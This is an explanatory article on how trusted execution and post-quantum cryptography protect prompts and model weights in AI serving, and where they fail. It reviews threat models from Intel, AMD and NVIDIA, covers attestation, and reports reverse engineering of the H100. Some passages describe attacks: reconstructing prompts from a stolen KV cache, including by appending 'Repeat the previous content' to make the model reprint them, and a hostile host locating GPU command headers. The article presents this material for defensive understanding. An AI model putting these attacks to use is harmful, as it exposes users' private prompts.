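# Trusted execution and post-quantum cryptography for AI model serving: what they protect and where they fail

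## How an AI service handles a prompt, and where it can be read

Trusted execution and post-quantum cryptography are techniques for protecting data that people send to computers they do not control. Trusted execution uses processor features to hide a program and its data from whoever runs the machine. Post-quantum cryptography replaces the public-key algorithms behind most internet security with new ones that should resist attacks even from a quantum computer. Companies have begun to apply both to AI model serving, which means running a large language model on remote servers and answering requests over the internet.

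An AI service holds two things worth stealing, its users' text and the model's weights. The text can be very private. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Health* (2026) reports that more than 230 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness. The weights are the numbers the model learned in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model without its owner. *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), a design paper by the security firm Pattern Labs and the AI developer Anthropic, estimates that the largest models have hundreds of billions to a few trillion weights.

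### One question, from the phone to the GPU and back

Suppose a patient asks a hosted chatbot whether her antidepressant is safe during pregnancy. The question is plain text on her phone, so malicious software there could read it, and nothing done on the server can prevent that.

The phone sends the question over TLS, the protocol that encrypts ordinary web traffic. The mobile network and the routers along the way can see where the message is going, how long it is and when it was sent, but they cannot read it.

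The encrypted connection usually ends well before the model. Large services put a load balancer, a server that spreads requests over many machines, at the edge of their network, and it often decrypts each request to route it. Sometimes another company does this. OpenAI uses the network company Cloudflare to decrypt requests to the US and EU addresses of its API, the interface through which other firms' software calls its models. If a hospital's software uses one of those addresses, its text can be read on Cloudflare's equipment before it reaches OpenAI's own servers. *Private Cloud Compute*, Apple's 2024 announcement of a private AI service, gives an example of exposure without malice, in which a load balancer that ends TLS may log thousands of user requests wholesale while engineers are troubleshooting.

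Behind the load balancer, the question reaches an API server, which checks the request and splits the text into tokens, the numbered word fragments that a model works with. Anyone with the model's vocabulary list can turn the numbers back into words, so this step does not protect the text. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025) identifies two components of the company's own service that must work on readable user data, this API server and the inference server that runs the model. Services with more components have more places where this happens, and *Model-Side Confidential Inference* (Aziz and Shende, 2025) adds monitoring systems, the middleware that connects AI agents to their tools, and retrievers, which fetch documents to go with a prompt.

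Logs matter more than most of these places because they last. OpenAI's API logs for detecting abuse may contain prompts and responses, and by default the company keeps them for up to 30 days, or longer where the law requires it. Staff with the right permissions can read a stored copy, as can an intruder who steals those permissions, and a court can order the company to hand it over. When the New York Times demanded users' conversations in a lawsuit, OpenAI warned in 2025 that losing would force it to give them to the newspaper's lawyers and paid consultants. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes an option under which the company does not keep an eligible API customer's prompts or answers once it has processed the request. This greatly shortens the exposure, though the servers still handle readable text while they work. The customer also has to trust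 OpenAI's promise because, as Apple points out, outside researchers generally cannot verify that a cloud AI service does not log something.

On the inference server, the main processor (CPU) receives the tokens, loads the weights and sends the graphics chip (GPU) its instructions. Biderman, Narayan and Ré stress in *Mind the Trust Gap*, a 2025 write-up of a prototype for private chat, that this CPU process handles the sensitive text and the weights itself, so securing the GPU alone would leave both exposed. The software that controls the physical server, called the host, can ordinarily read all of this. Cohere's *Security Model*, the documentation for an encrypted hosting product, states that the company supplying the hardware "can read anything in host memory" unless special protection stops it. Administrators can also log in to live machines remotely during an outage, and Apple gives the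 example of one who accidentally copies user data while trying to back up a failing server.

The GPU then runs the model on the prompt, which creates a second, less obvious copy of it. For each token, each layer of the model computes two vectors, a key and a value, which the model uses to process later tokens. Servers keep these vectors in a KV cache so that they need not recompute them for every new word of the answer. *Shadow in the Cache* (Luo, Shao and colleagues, 2025) shows that prompts can be reconstructed from this cache. Its most general attack needs the cache and a copy of the model's weights, and whoever runs the servers may well have both. The attacker runs a batch of candidate first tokens through the model, starting with the most likely, and measures how far each result is from the stolen cache. The correct token's distance is more than three standard deviations below the batch's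 average. The attacker fixes that token and repeats the process for the next position, so recovery time grows in proportion to the prompt's length. A cruder attack adds an instruction such as "Repeat the previous content" to the stolen cache and has the model output the prompt.

Luo and colleagues write that services almost always process, move and store the cache unencrypted, because encrypting gigabytes of it would slow the answers. One exception is described in OpenAI's API documentation, which says the company encrypts key and value data on the local storage of its GPU machines and keeps it for no more than 24 hours. The GPU still has to decrypt that data before using it.

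The model generates its answer one token at a time. The answer returns by the same path, so it can again be read on the inference server, the API server and the load balancer, and it may be written to the same logs.

The weights take a shorter path than the prompt. A company can keep them encrypted in storage, and according to Anthropic only the inference server needs them unencrypted. They pass through the CPU's memory into the GPU's and stay there for as long as the server offers that model, whereas a single question is gone from working memory fairly quickly. NVIDIA's *Architecture Summary* for protected AI serving lists the sensitive material as weights, prompts, responses, KV cache, intermediate results and request metadata. It requires any component that can read one of these unencrypted to be inside the protected area.

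### In transit, at rest and in use

Data may need encryption in three states. Encryption in transit protects data moving between machines, as TLS does for the patient's question. Encryption at rest protects stored data, such as the logs. Encryption in use would protect data while a processor is working on it. OpenAI describes ChatGPT conversations as encrypted at rest and in transit, which is standard practice but does not protect the data in most of the places above. The operator normally holds the key to data at rest, so this encryption protects against someone who steals a disk but does little to stop an employee whose job allows them to open the file.

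Messaging apps solve the problem with end-to-end encryption, where only the two phones have the keys. This works because the server only carries the message. An AI server has to multiply the user's numbers by the model's numbers, which it can't do usefully if they are protected by ordinary encryption. Pattern Labs and Anthropic write that the computation needs full access to the inputs, the outputs and the weights. OpenAI said in 2025 that its long-term roadmap included client-side encryption for ChatGPT messages, which would prevent even OpenAI from reading them. That is fairly straightforward for saved conversations, but something other than the phone still has to read a live question to answer it.

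Fully homomorphic encryption does allow arithmetic on encrypted data. Adding or multiplying two encrypted numbers gives the encrypted sum or product, which only the user can decrypt. But it is slow. Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation for Privacy-Preserving Llama 3 8B Inference*, ran a small model with 8 billion weights on an encrypted prompt of 128 tokens, roughly a hundred words. This took 366.4 seconds on one NVIDIA H100, a data-centre GPU, against 1,651.9 seconds for an earlier method on the same hardware. You, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TurboFHE*, later reached 94.5 seconds for a prompt of that length on one H100 and 25.3 seconds on eight. Those last two times cover only reading the prompt, before the first word of an answer, which one H100 does in a small fraction of a second on plain text. Speeds are improving quickly, but a service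 with millions of users and far larger models cannot work this way yet. Fan and colleagues' scheme also protects only the prompt, so the weights remain readable on the server. For now, encryption in use has to mean a weaker protection, in which the processor decrypts the data in a place where nobody else can look.

### The tools: keys, hashes and signatures

Symmetric encryption uses the same secret key to scramble and unscramble a message. The usual algorithm, AES, is fast enough to encrypt web traffic, disks and even a computer's memory as it runs. But both sides need the key before they can use it, and the patient's phone and the server have had no earlier contact in which to agree on one.

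Key exchange lets the phone and the server agree on a shared secret over a connection that others can read. Suppose both use the prime number 23 and the base 5, which everyone may know. The phone picks a secret number, 7, and sends the remainder when 5⁷ is divided by 23, which is 17. The server picks 3 and sends the remainder of 5³, which is 10. The phone then raises 10 to the power 7, the server raises 17 to the power 3, and after dividing by 23 both get the remainder 14. An eavesdropper has seen 23, 5, 17 and 10 but neither secret number. Trying every exponent takes a minute with numbers this small, but no known method on an ordinary computer finishes in a useful time when the numbers are hundreds of digits long. Today's TLS connections mostly do the same thing with points on a curve instead of powers. The secret number is a private key and the number sent in the open is a public key, and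 methods built on such pairs are called public-key cryptography.

A hash is a short fingerprint of a file. The common function SHA-256 turns any input, from one word to a whole operating system, into 256 bits, and changing a single letter of the input gives a completely different hash. Nobody knows how to find two inputs with the same SHA-256 hash, so comparing hashes is a reliable way to check that two copies of a program are identical.

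The holder of a private key can also use it to compute a digital signature from a message's hash. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that this holder signed exactly that message. Key exchange needs signatures because, without them, an impostor between the phone and the server could agree on a separate key with each and read everything they send.

A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a certain name, such as a chatbot's web address. A certificate authority signs it, a higher authority signs that authority's certificate, and the chain ends at one of a small set of root keys preinstalled on the phone. Chip makers run similar chains for the secret keys they build into individual processors.

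### Two different questions

A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a part of a processor that runs code and holds data so that the machine's owner and operating system cannot read or change them. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) defines a TEE by two properties, isolation from the rest of the machine and remote attestation. Remote attestation is a signed report that lets a distant device check which program is running inside the TEE before it trusts the machine. With both properties, the patient's phone can encrypt her question so that only the isolated program can decrypt it, and the load balancer passes along text it cannot read. A model owner can likewise withhold the decryption key for the weights until the report has been verified.

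A TEE's benefit depends on where the prompt is decrypted. Pattern Labs and Anthropic note that if the service decrypts the prompt before passing it into the TEE, the service provider has already seen it. *Confidential Prompting* (2024) sets out to improve an arrangement in which a protected virtual machine shuts out the cloud provider, but the AI company's own software still receives the prompt in plain text. TEEs also leave side channels, which let information escape through timing, sizes or access patterns. Cohere says its design does not fully remove this risk, or the risk of attacks that need deep physical access to the hardware.

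Post-quantum cryptography replaces the arithmetic in the key exchange, because a large enough quantum computer could recover the phone's secret 7 from the public 17, whatever the size of the numbers. It could also forge today's common signatures in a similar way. Post-quantum algorithms run on ordinary computers and rest on other mathematical problems, which have no known shortcut of this kind. The US standards are ML-KEM, for agreeing on a key, and ML-DSA, for signing. Symmetric encryption and hashes are much less vulnerable to quantum computers, so most of the replacement work is in key exchange and signatures. Traffic sent today is also at risk, since someone can record it now and decrypt it years later.

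A TEE limits who can read data on the server, while post-quantum cryptography is meant to keep the encryption between machines from being broken by quantum computers. If the patient's chatbot used only post-quantum cryptography, her question would cross the internet safely, but an engineer could read it on the server. If it used only a TEE, nobody on the server could read the question, but a spy who had recorded the connection could decrypt it once the key exchange was broken. Post-quantum cryptography also matters to the TEE itself, because attestation relies on signatures, and a forged signature could pass off an ordinary machine as a protected one. Some vendors sell the two together. Chutes' *End-to-End Encrypted AI Inference with Post-Quantum Cryptography* advertises prompts that the user's machine encrypts with post-quantum algorithms and that only a TEE decrypts.

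### Kinds of evidence

The evidence for claims about these protections varies widely in strength. Design documents describe what the builders intend and whom they choose to trust, but provide little evidence that the finished system behaves that way. Anthropic calls its own 2025 account a sketch. Reverse engineering, in which outsiders take apart poorly documented hardware or firmware, can show what one version of a chip actually does. Benchmarks measure how much the protection slows the models and settings tested.

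A formal proof can rule out every attack of a given type on a protocol if the mathematical description matches the real machine, but mismatches are easy to miss. A successful laboratory attack proves that a particular product fails against a person with particular access, but it doesn't show how often anyone does this in practice. A failed attempt proves very little. Traffic measurements detect what leaks from a TEE that is working as designed. Cryptanalysis, the attempt to break algorithms mathematically, can show that an algorithm is weak but not that it is strong, so confidence in a new algorithm comes mostly from years of capable people failing to break it.

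Running services show that a design works with real users and real costs. In June 2026 Apple announced in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that it would run some of its AI requests in Google's data centres, on Intel processors and NVIDIA GPUs with their protected modes switched on. Apple promises to publish all the software for inspection. How much such a service proves about privacy depends on what people outside the company can check.

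## Threat models: who is kept out, and who is not

A threat model lists the attackers a system should withstand and those its designers chose to exclude. It is evidence only of what the designers intend, but it is worth reading closely because chip makers have answered several published attacks by pointing out that their threat models excluded those attacks.

### Three parties who distrust each other

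Pattern Labs and Anthropic build their 2025 design around three parties. The data owner, such as a patient asking about her antidepressant, sends the prompts. The model owner is usually the company that trained the model, although a hospital that adapts someone else's model to its own records may own the result. The service provider runs the computers, and may rent out virtual machines or sell access to hosted models, as Amazon does with Bedrock.

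The patient fears that either company will read her question or keep it. The model owner fears that someone at the provider will copy the weights. NVIDIA's *Building a Zero-Trust Architecture for Confidential AI Factories* describes the provider's fear that the code it has to run for other people may be malicious and try to take over the server. The provider also benefits from being unable to read its customers' data, because it can reassure them more easily and has less to leak.

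Often two of the three parties are the same organisation, which changes what a TEE is for. If an AI company runs its own data centre, the weights stay on its own hardware, and the main question is whether users need to trust the company. If a hospital runs another company's proprietary model on its own servers, the prompts stay in the hospital, and the main concern is protecting the model owner's weights.

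### Protecting prompts, weights or both

Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat protecting user data and protecting the model as separate goals. A service can guard its weights in a TEE while its staff read every prompt, or it can protect the prompts sent to a model that anyone can download.

On the data side, only the user and the model should be able to read or change the prompts and answers. The paper adds an optional requirement that users can check which program handles their text and audit what it does with it. Without this, the text may still be confidential, but the user "must explicitly trust the model owner". This option matters a great deal to someone using an ordinary chatbot, because the model owner is the company she is worried about.

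A model's owner can place its weights on a cloud provider's or a customer's machines without handing them over. For models whose theft would be dangerous, Pattern Labs and Anthropic follow a 2024 report by the research organisation RAND, which defines five levels of security for weights. The top two levels are meant to withstand attackers as capable as states. At these levels, RAND wants the TEE to resist physical attacks, the encryption key to stay inside it, and auditors to approve the code beforehand. The chip makers' own documents, discussed below, show how hard it is to resist physical attacks.

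The proposed system has three components. The inference service has a program inside the TEE and ordinary programs outside it, which start the protected program and carry its messages. A provisioning procedure encrypts the finished weights for storage. A build environment turns source code into the program that will run in the TEE. That program is a generic loader that receives its secrets only once it is running, so anyone may read its code.

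The model weights reach a TEE through key release, in which a key management service hands over the key that decrypts them only after the TEE passes attestation. The program in the TEE sends the service an attestation report that includes a temporary public key. The service checks the report, encrypts the weights key with the temporary public key and sends it back, and only the program in the TEE can decrypt it. A user's phone can protect a prompt in much the same way, by checking the report and encrypting the prompt with the public key in it.

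How well the weights are protected depends heavily on who runs the key service. A cloud provider's own service is the most convenient, but an attacker who takes over the model owner's cloud administrator account could edit the access policy and decrypt the weights without attacking the TEE. The provider could also bypass the policy. An owner that runs the service on its own machine avoids both problems but has to write the code that checks attestation reports, which is easy to get wrong. Running the key service inside the TEE keeps the key from everybody, and RAND's top levels effectively require this. However, some TEEs have no permanent storage, so engineers may have to keep the service running continuously to preserve the key.

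### How such a system could fail

Pattern Labs and Anthropic assume that the attacker controls every machine, network link and storage bucket outside the TEE. They adopt the industry definition from the Confidential Computing Consortium, under which going through the machine's owner should be "not an economically or logically viable attack during execution", and don't claim that the TEE is unbreakable. How much protection this gives depends on what the data is worth to the attacker. Spending $50,000 to read one patient's question makes no sense, but the same attack would be cheap for a rival who wanted the weights of a leading model.

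The paper separates flaws in third-party parts, such as chips, drivers and encryption algorithms, from mistakes made by the service's own engineers. Attackers can exploit many of these mistakes without a flaw in the chip. A TEE may have a debug mode in which an outsider can watch the program run, so a key service that releases the weights key to a program in that mode exposes the weights. If engineers retire a protected program because it has a security hole but forget to revoke its permission to fetch the key, an attacker can start the old version, exploit the hole and read the weights. Attestation still works correctly in this case, because the report accurately identifies a program that the key service accepts.

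The build environment is another target, because malicious code inserted there ends up inside the TEE with the decrypted data. At the Black Hat security conference in 2016, Aumasson and Merino showed that the build tools for an earlier kind of TEE were downloaded over an unencrypted connection, so an attacker on the network could have replaced them. Insiders are also a threat, because if the model owner builds the program alone, nobody else can be sure that it matches the published source. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's main remedy is a reproducible build, in which each party compiles the same source and checks that the results are identical. Every step has to be reproducible, including the final packaging, or the comparison fails.

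### What the chip makers include and exclude

Most AI services that use TEEs run a confidential virtual machine, a whole virtual machine inside a TEE. Intel's version is called TDX and AMD's is SEV-SNP. Both are meant to protect the virtual machine from the hypervisor, the program that normally creates and controls it.

In its white paper on TDX, Intel treats the platform's administrator, the host operating system, the hypervisor, the start-up firmware and attached devices as untrusted. It trusts the Intel processor, some Intel software and the component that signs attestation reports. Similarly, AMD (2020) treats everything except AMD's hardware and firmware and the virtual machine itself as untrusted, "assumed to be malicious, potentially conspiring with other untrusted components". For earlier versions of the technology, AMD had assumed a "benign but vulnerable" hypervisor, one that has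 bugs but is not malicious.

These boundaries move trust from the cloud provider to the chip maker, but they still require trust in a lot of software. Intel's security specification for Linux inside TDX counts everything running in the virtual machine as part of the trusted computing base, the hardware and software that must behave correctly for the protection to hold. Some of this base is hard for outsiders to inspect. When Google reviewed version 1.5 of the TDX module, its engineers could not examine a component called MCHECK because they did not have the source code. Intel and Microsoft also left MCHECK out of a joint review, though they noted that the security of everything they did review relied on it.

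Both processor makers exclude denial of service against the customer from their threat models. Intel says preventing it is "not a security objective", and AMD points out that a malicious hypervisor can always choose never to run a virtual machine. The exclusion is deliberate because the provider must be able to take its server back from a customer who misbehaves. The hardware does stop a customer from locking the provider out.

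AMD and Intel defend against some physical attacks but not others. Both protect against the cold-boot attack, in which someone removes memory chips and reads them elsewhere, because the chips hold only encrypted data. AMD puts tampering with the memory bus of a running machine out of scope, arguing that it is complicated and requires considerable resources and close access to the machine. Intel's white paper claims limited protection against someone who alters the memory of a running machine, but Intel "does not defend against replay of memory through physical attacks". In a replay, the attacker puts back an old encrypted copy of some data, and the processor accepts it as current because there is no guarantee of freshness, meaning that data read from memory is the latest version written there.

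In a technical paper, Intel (2026) claims that TDX provides confidentiality, integrity and replay protection against hostile software. Against physical attacks, confidentiality is only partial, because identical data written to the same address under the same key always produces the same encrypted result. Someone who watches the memory bus for long enough can therefore build a dictionary matching encrypted values to plain ones. TDX's basic mode provides no integrity protection against physical attackers, a stricter mode provides partial protection, and neither prevents physical replay.

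Processor makers also exclude many side channels from their threat models. AMD does not specifically block attacks in which the hypervisor learns about a virtual machine from its use of shared processor structures, such as caches. AMD's *Quality-of-Service Feature Side Channels* applies this exclusion to a newer set of attacks and advises developers to use constant-time algorithms, whose running time does not depend on secret data. This leaves the defense to whoever writes the software in the TEE. The exclusion may be narrowing, since AMD lists "Physical & Side Channel Attack Mitigations" among the features of its EPYC 9006 processors, but the feature table does not show how much they cover.

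NVIDIA's threat model for the GPU includes attacks on its connection to the processor. *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs* (Nertney and Mandakolathur, 2025) describes encryption that should "safeguard against physical attacks on link layers", so a device that snoops on this bus should record only encrypted data. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (Gu, Stephen and colleagues, 2025) pieces together the rest of the threat model for the H100 from scattered documents, open driver code and experiments. The attacker may change the GPU's settings, try to install malicious firmware, or move the GPU to another virtual machine in the hope of finding leftover data. But the model excludes opening the GPU package to probe the wires between its cores and its memory, as "highly impractical in real-world scenarios". NVIDIA therefore protects the GPU's memory during use with access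 controls rather than encryption. This is more reasonable for a GPU, whose memory is sealed in the same package as its cores, than for a processor, whose memory usually sits on separate modules that a technician can unplug.

In NVIDIA's requirements, Nertney and Mandakolathur require AMD processors to support SEV, the older technology, but only recommend SEV-SNP. A buyer who met just the minimum would have a protected GPU attached to a virtual machine whose designers had assumed the hypervisor was not malicious.

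### Adversaries against protections

The table below compares how well four protections keep the patient's question and the model's weights from people who might want them. The TLS column assumes that the connection ends at the company's load balancer, as it usually does. The TEE column assumes that the phone checks the attestation report and that only the TEE can decrypt the prompt. "Future" marks a defence against someone who can break today's public-key algorithms, with a quantum computer or otherwise.

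| Adversary | TLS | TEE | Post-quantum key exchange | Post-quantum signatures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside hacker | Partly. It hides text on the network but not on a server the hacker has entered. | Mostly. Control of the host does not open the TEE, but a bug in the protected program might. | Future. It protects traffic the hacker has stored. | Future. They stop the hacker from impersonating the service. |
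| Co-tenant on the same server | No. The server has already decrypted the text. | Mostly. It blocks direct memory reads, but some side channels remain. | No. A neighbour attacks the machine, not the connection. | No. A neighbour has little use for a forged signature. |
| Rogue administrator | No. Administrators work where TLS ends. | Mostly. This is its main purpose, though the administrator can still shut it down. | Future. It protects traffic saved on its way to the TEE. | Future. They stop a forged report from passing off an ordinary machine as a TEE. |
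| Technician with rack access | No. The text is readable beyond the load balancer. | Partly. It covers removed memory chips and the GPU link, but not all attacks on running memory. | Little. It protects network cables, not the memory bus. | No. A technician who extracts a real attestation key need not forge anything. |
| The AI company itself | No. The company is the other end of the connection. | Partly. The company writes the protected program, so outsiders must be able to check it. | No. It secures the route to whatever program the company runs. | No. The company's signatures are genuine. |
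| State that compels access | No. The order goes to whoever holds the readable text. | Partly. The operator cannot hand over what it cannot read, but a state could demand a different program. | No. An order avoids the encryption altogether. | No. A signer acting under orders produces valid signatures. |
| State that records traffic | For now. Breaking the key exchange later would expose the text. | No. The recording happens outside the server. | Yes. This is its main purpose, though message sizes and times stay visible. | No. Forging a signature later does not open an old session. |

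The technician's row depends on whether the chip is physically guarded, which attestation does not show. The attestation key, which is secret and signs reports, belongs to a particular chip, and the report is equally valid whether that chip is in a guarded data centre or an attacker's garage. Researchers have extracted such keys with an interposer, a small circuit placed between a memory module and its slot. Intel replied that its memory encryption is not meant to cover these attacks, and advised that "relying parties should understand the physical protection properties of the platforms they are trusting".

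That advice is hard for a patient with a phone to follow. *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)*, by Intel engineers Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney (2026), proposes a partial answer, a signed statement that a specific machine belongs to a named owner. Either the owner, a cloud company or a fleet manager would sign it, not Intel. The patient's phone could then refuse a machine in a garage. The statement would not stop a dishonest technician employed by the named owner, so users still have to trust the operator's locks, cameras and hiring to prevent live memory attacks.

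Recorded traffic threatens the weights as well as the prompts. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a thief could copy the encrypted weights from storage and keep them until a way to decrypt them appears, a strategy known as harvest now, decrypt later. The weights would normally be under symmetric encryption, which quantum computers barely threaten, but in their key release procedure the key to the weights crosses the network under public-key encryption. A thief who had also recorded that exchange would only need to break the public-key encryption. A model owner who wants the weights to stay secret for ten years therefore has the same reason as the patient to adopt post-quantum key exchange, including on connections that customers never see.

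### What no cell covers

Allen and colleagues describe a trusted computer as one that aims to guarantee that a correctly constructed program does what it is told. A TEE does not protect against flaws in the program itself, and NVIDIA states that confidential execution "doesn't prevent vulnerabilities within the application". For example, a mistake in the code that reads incoming requests could let an attacker run commands inside the TEE, where the prompts are readable. The risk is considerable because an inference server typically includes an operating system and large libraries such as PyTorch, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that a flaw in any of them puts the whole server at risk.

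The program may also be free of bugs and still do something the user would object to. Suppose the company writes a server that saves every prompt to a log its staff can read. The processor computes the program's measurement, a cryptographic hash of the software loaded into the TEE, and signs a truthful report. If that hash is on the phone's list of approved programs, the phone sends the question, and every step has worked as designed. To catch this, someone outside the company has to read the source code, confirm that it produces the same hash, and tell users what the program does. Pattern Labs and Anthropic's generic loader is fairly easy to publish, because the valuable part is in the weights. Publishing would be much harder for a company that regards its fast serving code as a trade secret.

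The table also doesn't cover copying a model through its answers. A customer can send a very large number of prompts, collect the responses and train another model to imitate them. The copy won't contain the original weights, but it may reproduce much of what made them valuable. Every request arrives over a sound connection and every answer comes from a healthy TEE, so none of the four protections blocks this. Companies can look for suspicious patterns across accounts, but this usually means reading prompts, which the data protections are supposed to prevent. The checks would have to run inside the TEE as part of the attested program, which would make the program larger and create a reason to keep records.

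## How processor and GPU enclaves work, and what attestation proves

Confidential virtual machines and protected GPUs both keep data readable inside a hardware boundary, and everything that crosses the boundary should be encrypted. Intel and AMD describe their confidential virtual machines in detailed specifications. NVIDIA publishes overviews, patents and the source code of some drivers, but the GPU's firmware and most of CUDA, the software through which programs use its GPUs, are closed source.

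Much of what outsiders know about the H100 comes from reverse engineering, chiefly by the IBM and Ohio State University team that pieced together its threat model. In *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge*, the later conference version of that study, Gu, Valdez and colleagues (2026) could not look inside the chip, so they inferred what it did from the data entering and leaving it. They added logging to NVIDIA's open-source drivers, put a modified copy of the encryption library OpenSSL underneath CUDA to record its calls, dumped shared memory from the host's side, and compared the results with NVIDIA's patents. They tested a single H100 attached to a virtual machine on an AMD server, with driver versions 550 and 570, so their findings may not hold for other chips or later drivers.

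### Inside a confidential virtual machine

A hypervisor can normally read the memory of every virtual machine it runs. For a confidential virtual machine, the processor creates a key that is used only for that machine and only while it runs. The processor's memory controller encrypts whatever the machine writes to its private memory and decrypts it when the machine reads it back. A patient's question to the model is unencrypted in the processor's registers and caches, but the memory modules hold it only as ciphertext, and the hypervisor never has the key.

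Encryption alone would not stop the hypervisor from tampering with a virtual machine's memory, because the hypervisor decides which physical page sits behind each of the machine's addresses. It could swap two of the machine's pages or restore an older copy of one, and the machine might decrypt the wrong data without detecting the change. AMD and Intel therefore both check who owns each page. AMD's processors keep a table that records, for each 4-kilobyte page, which virtual machine owns it and the address where that machine expects it. The processor blocks writes by anyone else, and if the hypervisor puts a different page behind an address, the machine gets an error instead of the wrong data. Intel uses the TDX module, software that Intel signs and that runs in a processor mode closed to the hypervisor. The hypervisor must go through this module to make any change to a private page.

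All these checks happen inside the processor, so they do not cover the physical replay attacks that both makers exclude.

Disks, network cards and GPUs can read and write memory without the processor handling each byte, and the host controls most devices. Nertney (2023) explains in NVIDIA's white paper *Confidential Compute on NVIDIA Hopper H100* that TDX and SEV-SNP let devices access only the pages that the virtual machine has marked as shared. The hardware blocks devices from accessing the remaining pages, which are private.

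A network card only has to carry data, so the virtual machine can encrypt a message in private memory and copy the ciphertext to a shared page, and the card can send it without decrypting it. A GPU has to compute on the data, so it needs the data decrypted. The protected area therefore has to include the GPU, while the PCIe bus that connects it to the processor stays outside.

### Starting the GPU

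Besides the cores that run the model, the H100 contains several small processors. The foundation security processor starts early and checks firmware. The system processor manages the GPU and communicates with the driver in the virtual machine. A security engine called SEC2 verifies and decrypts incoming data, and copy engines move data in and out.

In secure boot, each stage verifies the next stage's signature before running it. Gu and colleagues traced the stages that involve the driver. The driver loads two firmware images into shared memory, where the host could alter them, and sends the foundation processor their location, hashes and signatures. The foundation processor checks the first image and runs it. The first image then copies the second into the GPU's own memory and checks it there. An altered image would fail these checks because only NVIDIA can sign the images.

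Gu and colleagues could not see how SEC2 starts, because that happens entirely on the chip. Public accounts of the design also differ on which engine does what. According to a 2023 talk at NVIDIA's developer conference, the foundation processor switches on the protected mode and produces attestation reports, but the company's patents assign both jobs to SEC2. Gu and colleagues lean towards SEC2 and argue that the choice of engine makes no difference to security, since both are inside the trusted boundary. That seems right, although it is a little uncomfortable that outsiders cannot settle which component signs the report.

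The driver and the system processor also agree on keys, using SPDM, an industry protocol that lets a computer authenticate a device and set up an encrypted session with it. According to Nertney, this is a Diffie-Hellman exchange, the same kind that let the phone and the server agree on the secret 14. The driver and the system processor derive 44 keys from their shared secret. Six protect traffic with the system processor, six protect traffic to SEC2, and 32 belong to the eight copy engines, which use separate keys for each direction and separate keys for ordinary programs and the operating system's kernel. The security firm CENSUS also counted 44 active keys, out of 112 slots in the driver's key store, when it tested an Intel and H100 server on Google Cloud for *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025).

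Most of the GPU's memory becomes the compute protected region. The cores that run the model can use only this region, and trying to access memory outside it causes a fault. The copy engines encrypt data leaving the region, and decrypt and check data entering it. NVIDIA isolates the GPU's memory but does not encrypt it, so the model runs at the GPU's normal memory speed. However, anyone who got past the isolation could read the prompts, the KV cache and the weights.

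The host can normally also read and change a GPU's control registers and memory through address windows on the PCIe bus. In protected mode, a firewall is supposed to close these windows. Gu and colleagues tested the register window by reading all 16 megabytes of it, four bytes at a time, as a hostile host might. With protection off, about 333,000 of the roughly 4.2 million reads (7.94%) returned a value. With protection on, 1,042 did, and nearly all the rest returned zero. NVIDIA has not published what those 1,042 fields contain, so Gu and colleagues could not tell whether they matter. They ask NVIDIA to explain why each one has to stay readable.

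Data centres also manage servers through a small separate computer on the motherboard, which technicians can log into over its own network connection. Nertney writes that the protected GPU exposes only basic information about the card's health through this route, and that it disables the hardware debugging port and performance counters. NVIDIA also offers a developer mode that keeps the encryption on but re-enables the counters. A server in that mode looks protected in most respects, so whoever checks it has to make sure the mode is off.

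When a GPU passes from one customer's virtual machine to another, the first customer's data must not remain in its memory. Changing the protection mode forces a reset, during which a lock blocks the GPU's memory until firmware has wiped it and the registers. The session keys are also lost. The GPU cannot set up a new session with a driver until it has been reset this way, so a host cannot detach a GPU and attach it to its own virtual machine to look for leftover data. This account of the reset comes from NVIDIA. Gu and colleagues instead observed a smaller-scale wipe, in which the driver frees some memory during a session and sends signed commands to SEC2 to overwrite it with zeros.

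### From the virtual machine to the GPU and back

The server has converted the patient's question about her antidepressant into tokens and holds them in private memory, which the GPU cannot access. The driver encrypts the tokens and copies the ciphertext to a staging buffer in shared memory, which the virtual machine, the GPU and the host can all access. A copy engine fetches the ciphertext over the PCIe bus, decrypts it and writes the tokens to the protected region. The answer returns the same way, encrypted with a different key.

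The encryption, AES-GCM with 256-bit keys, attaches a tag to each message. The receiver recomputes the tag, so the host cannot change the tokens unnoticed. Both sides also count messages and use the count in the encryption. If the host resends a recorded message, the receiver's count has changed and the tag does not match. The bus to the GPU is therefore protected against replay, while the processor's own memory lacks this protection against physical attackers.

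This description of the path comes from NVIDIA, and outside evidence is thinnest for the prompt itself. CUDA, which is closed source, handles the copying of prompts, weights and model code. Gu and colleagues recorded CUDA collecting its two sets of keys, one for SEC2 and one for the copy engines, and calling OpenSSL to encrypt data. They label the rest of the route "reasoned speculation", and they mark both the confidentiality and the integrity of the CUDA path as unknown in their summary of six data paths.

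For the other five, they could compare NVIDIA's claims with the traffic. Nertney writes that the staging buffer will only contain encrypted data, and that the system encrypts and authenticates command buffers, synchronisation signals and other internal driver data. The contents of messages were protected, but some of the bookkeeping around them was not.

| Traffic between virtual machine and GPU | What the encryption or signing covers | What the host can still see or change |
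|---|---|---|
| Commands to the GPU's system processor | The commands and replies | Message headers and queue positions. The host might reorder, repeat or drop commands. |
| Memory copies through the system processor | The data | The time taken, which separates 4,096-byte copies from small ones. |
| Reports of memory faults | The reports | A counter that moves when a fault occurs. The authors rate the risk as low. |
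| Automatic movement of pages between processor and GPU memory | The pages and the main command queues | Queue pointers and completion signals on the channel that SEC2 uses for set-up. |
| Commands to wipe memory | Signatures stop changes | The commands themselves, and the signal that a wipe has finished, which the host might forge. |
| CUDA: prompts, weights and model code | Unknown in detail | Unknown |

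A hostile host could exploit the gap through the command queue, for example. The queue's addresses are in a table somewhere in the virtual machine's memory, and the table's first entry is its own address. The host can search memory page by page until it finds a page whose first number equals that page's address, then use the table to find every message header. One header field gives the number of blocks in the message. According to the paper, when that number is more than one, it identifies the type of command with high accuracy.

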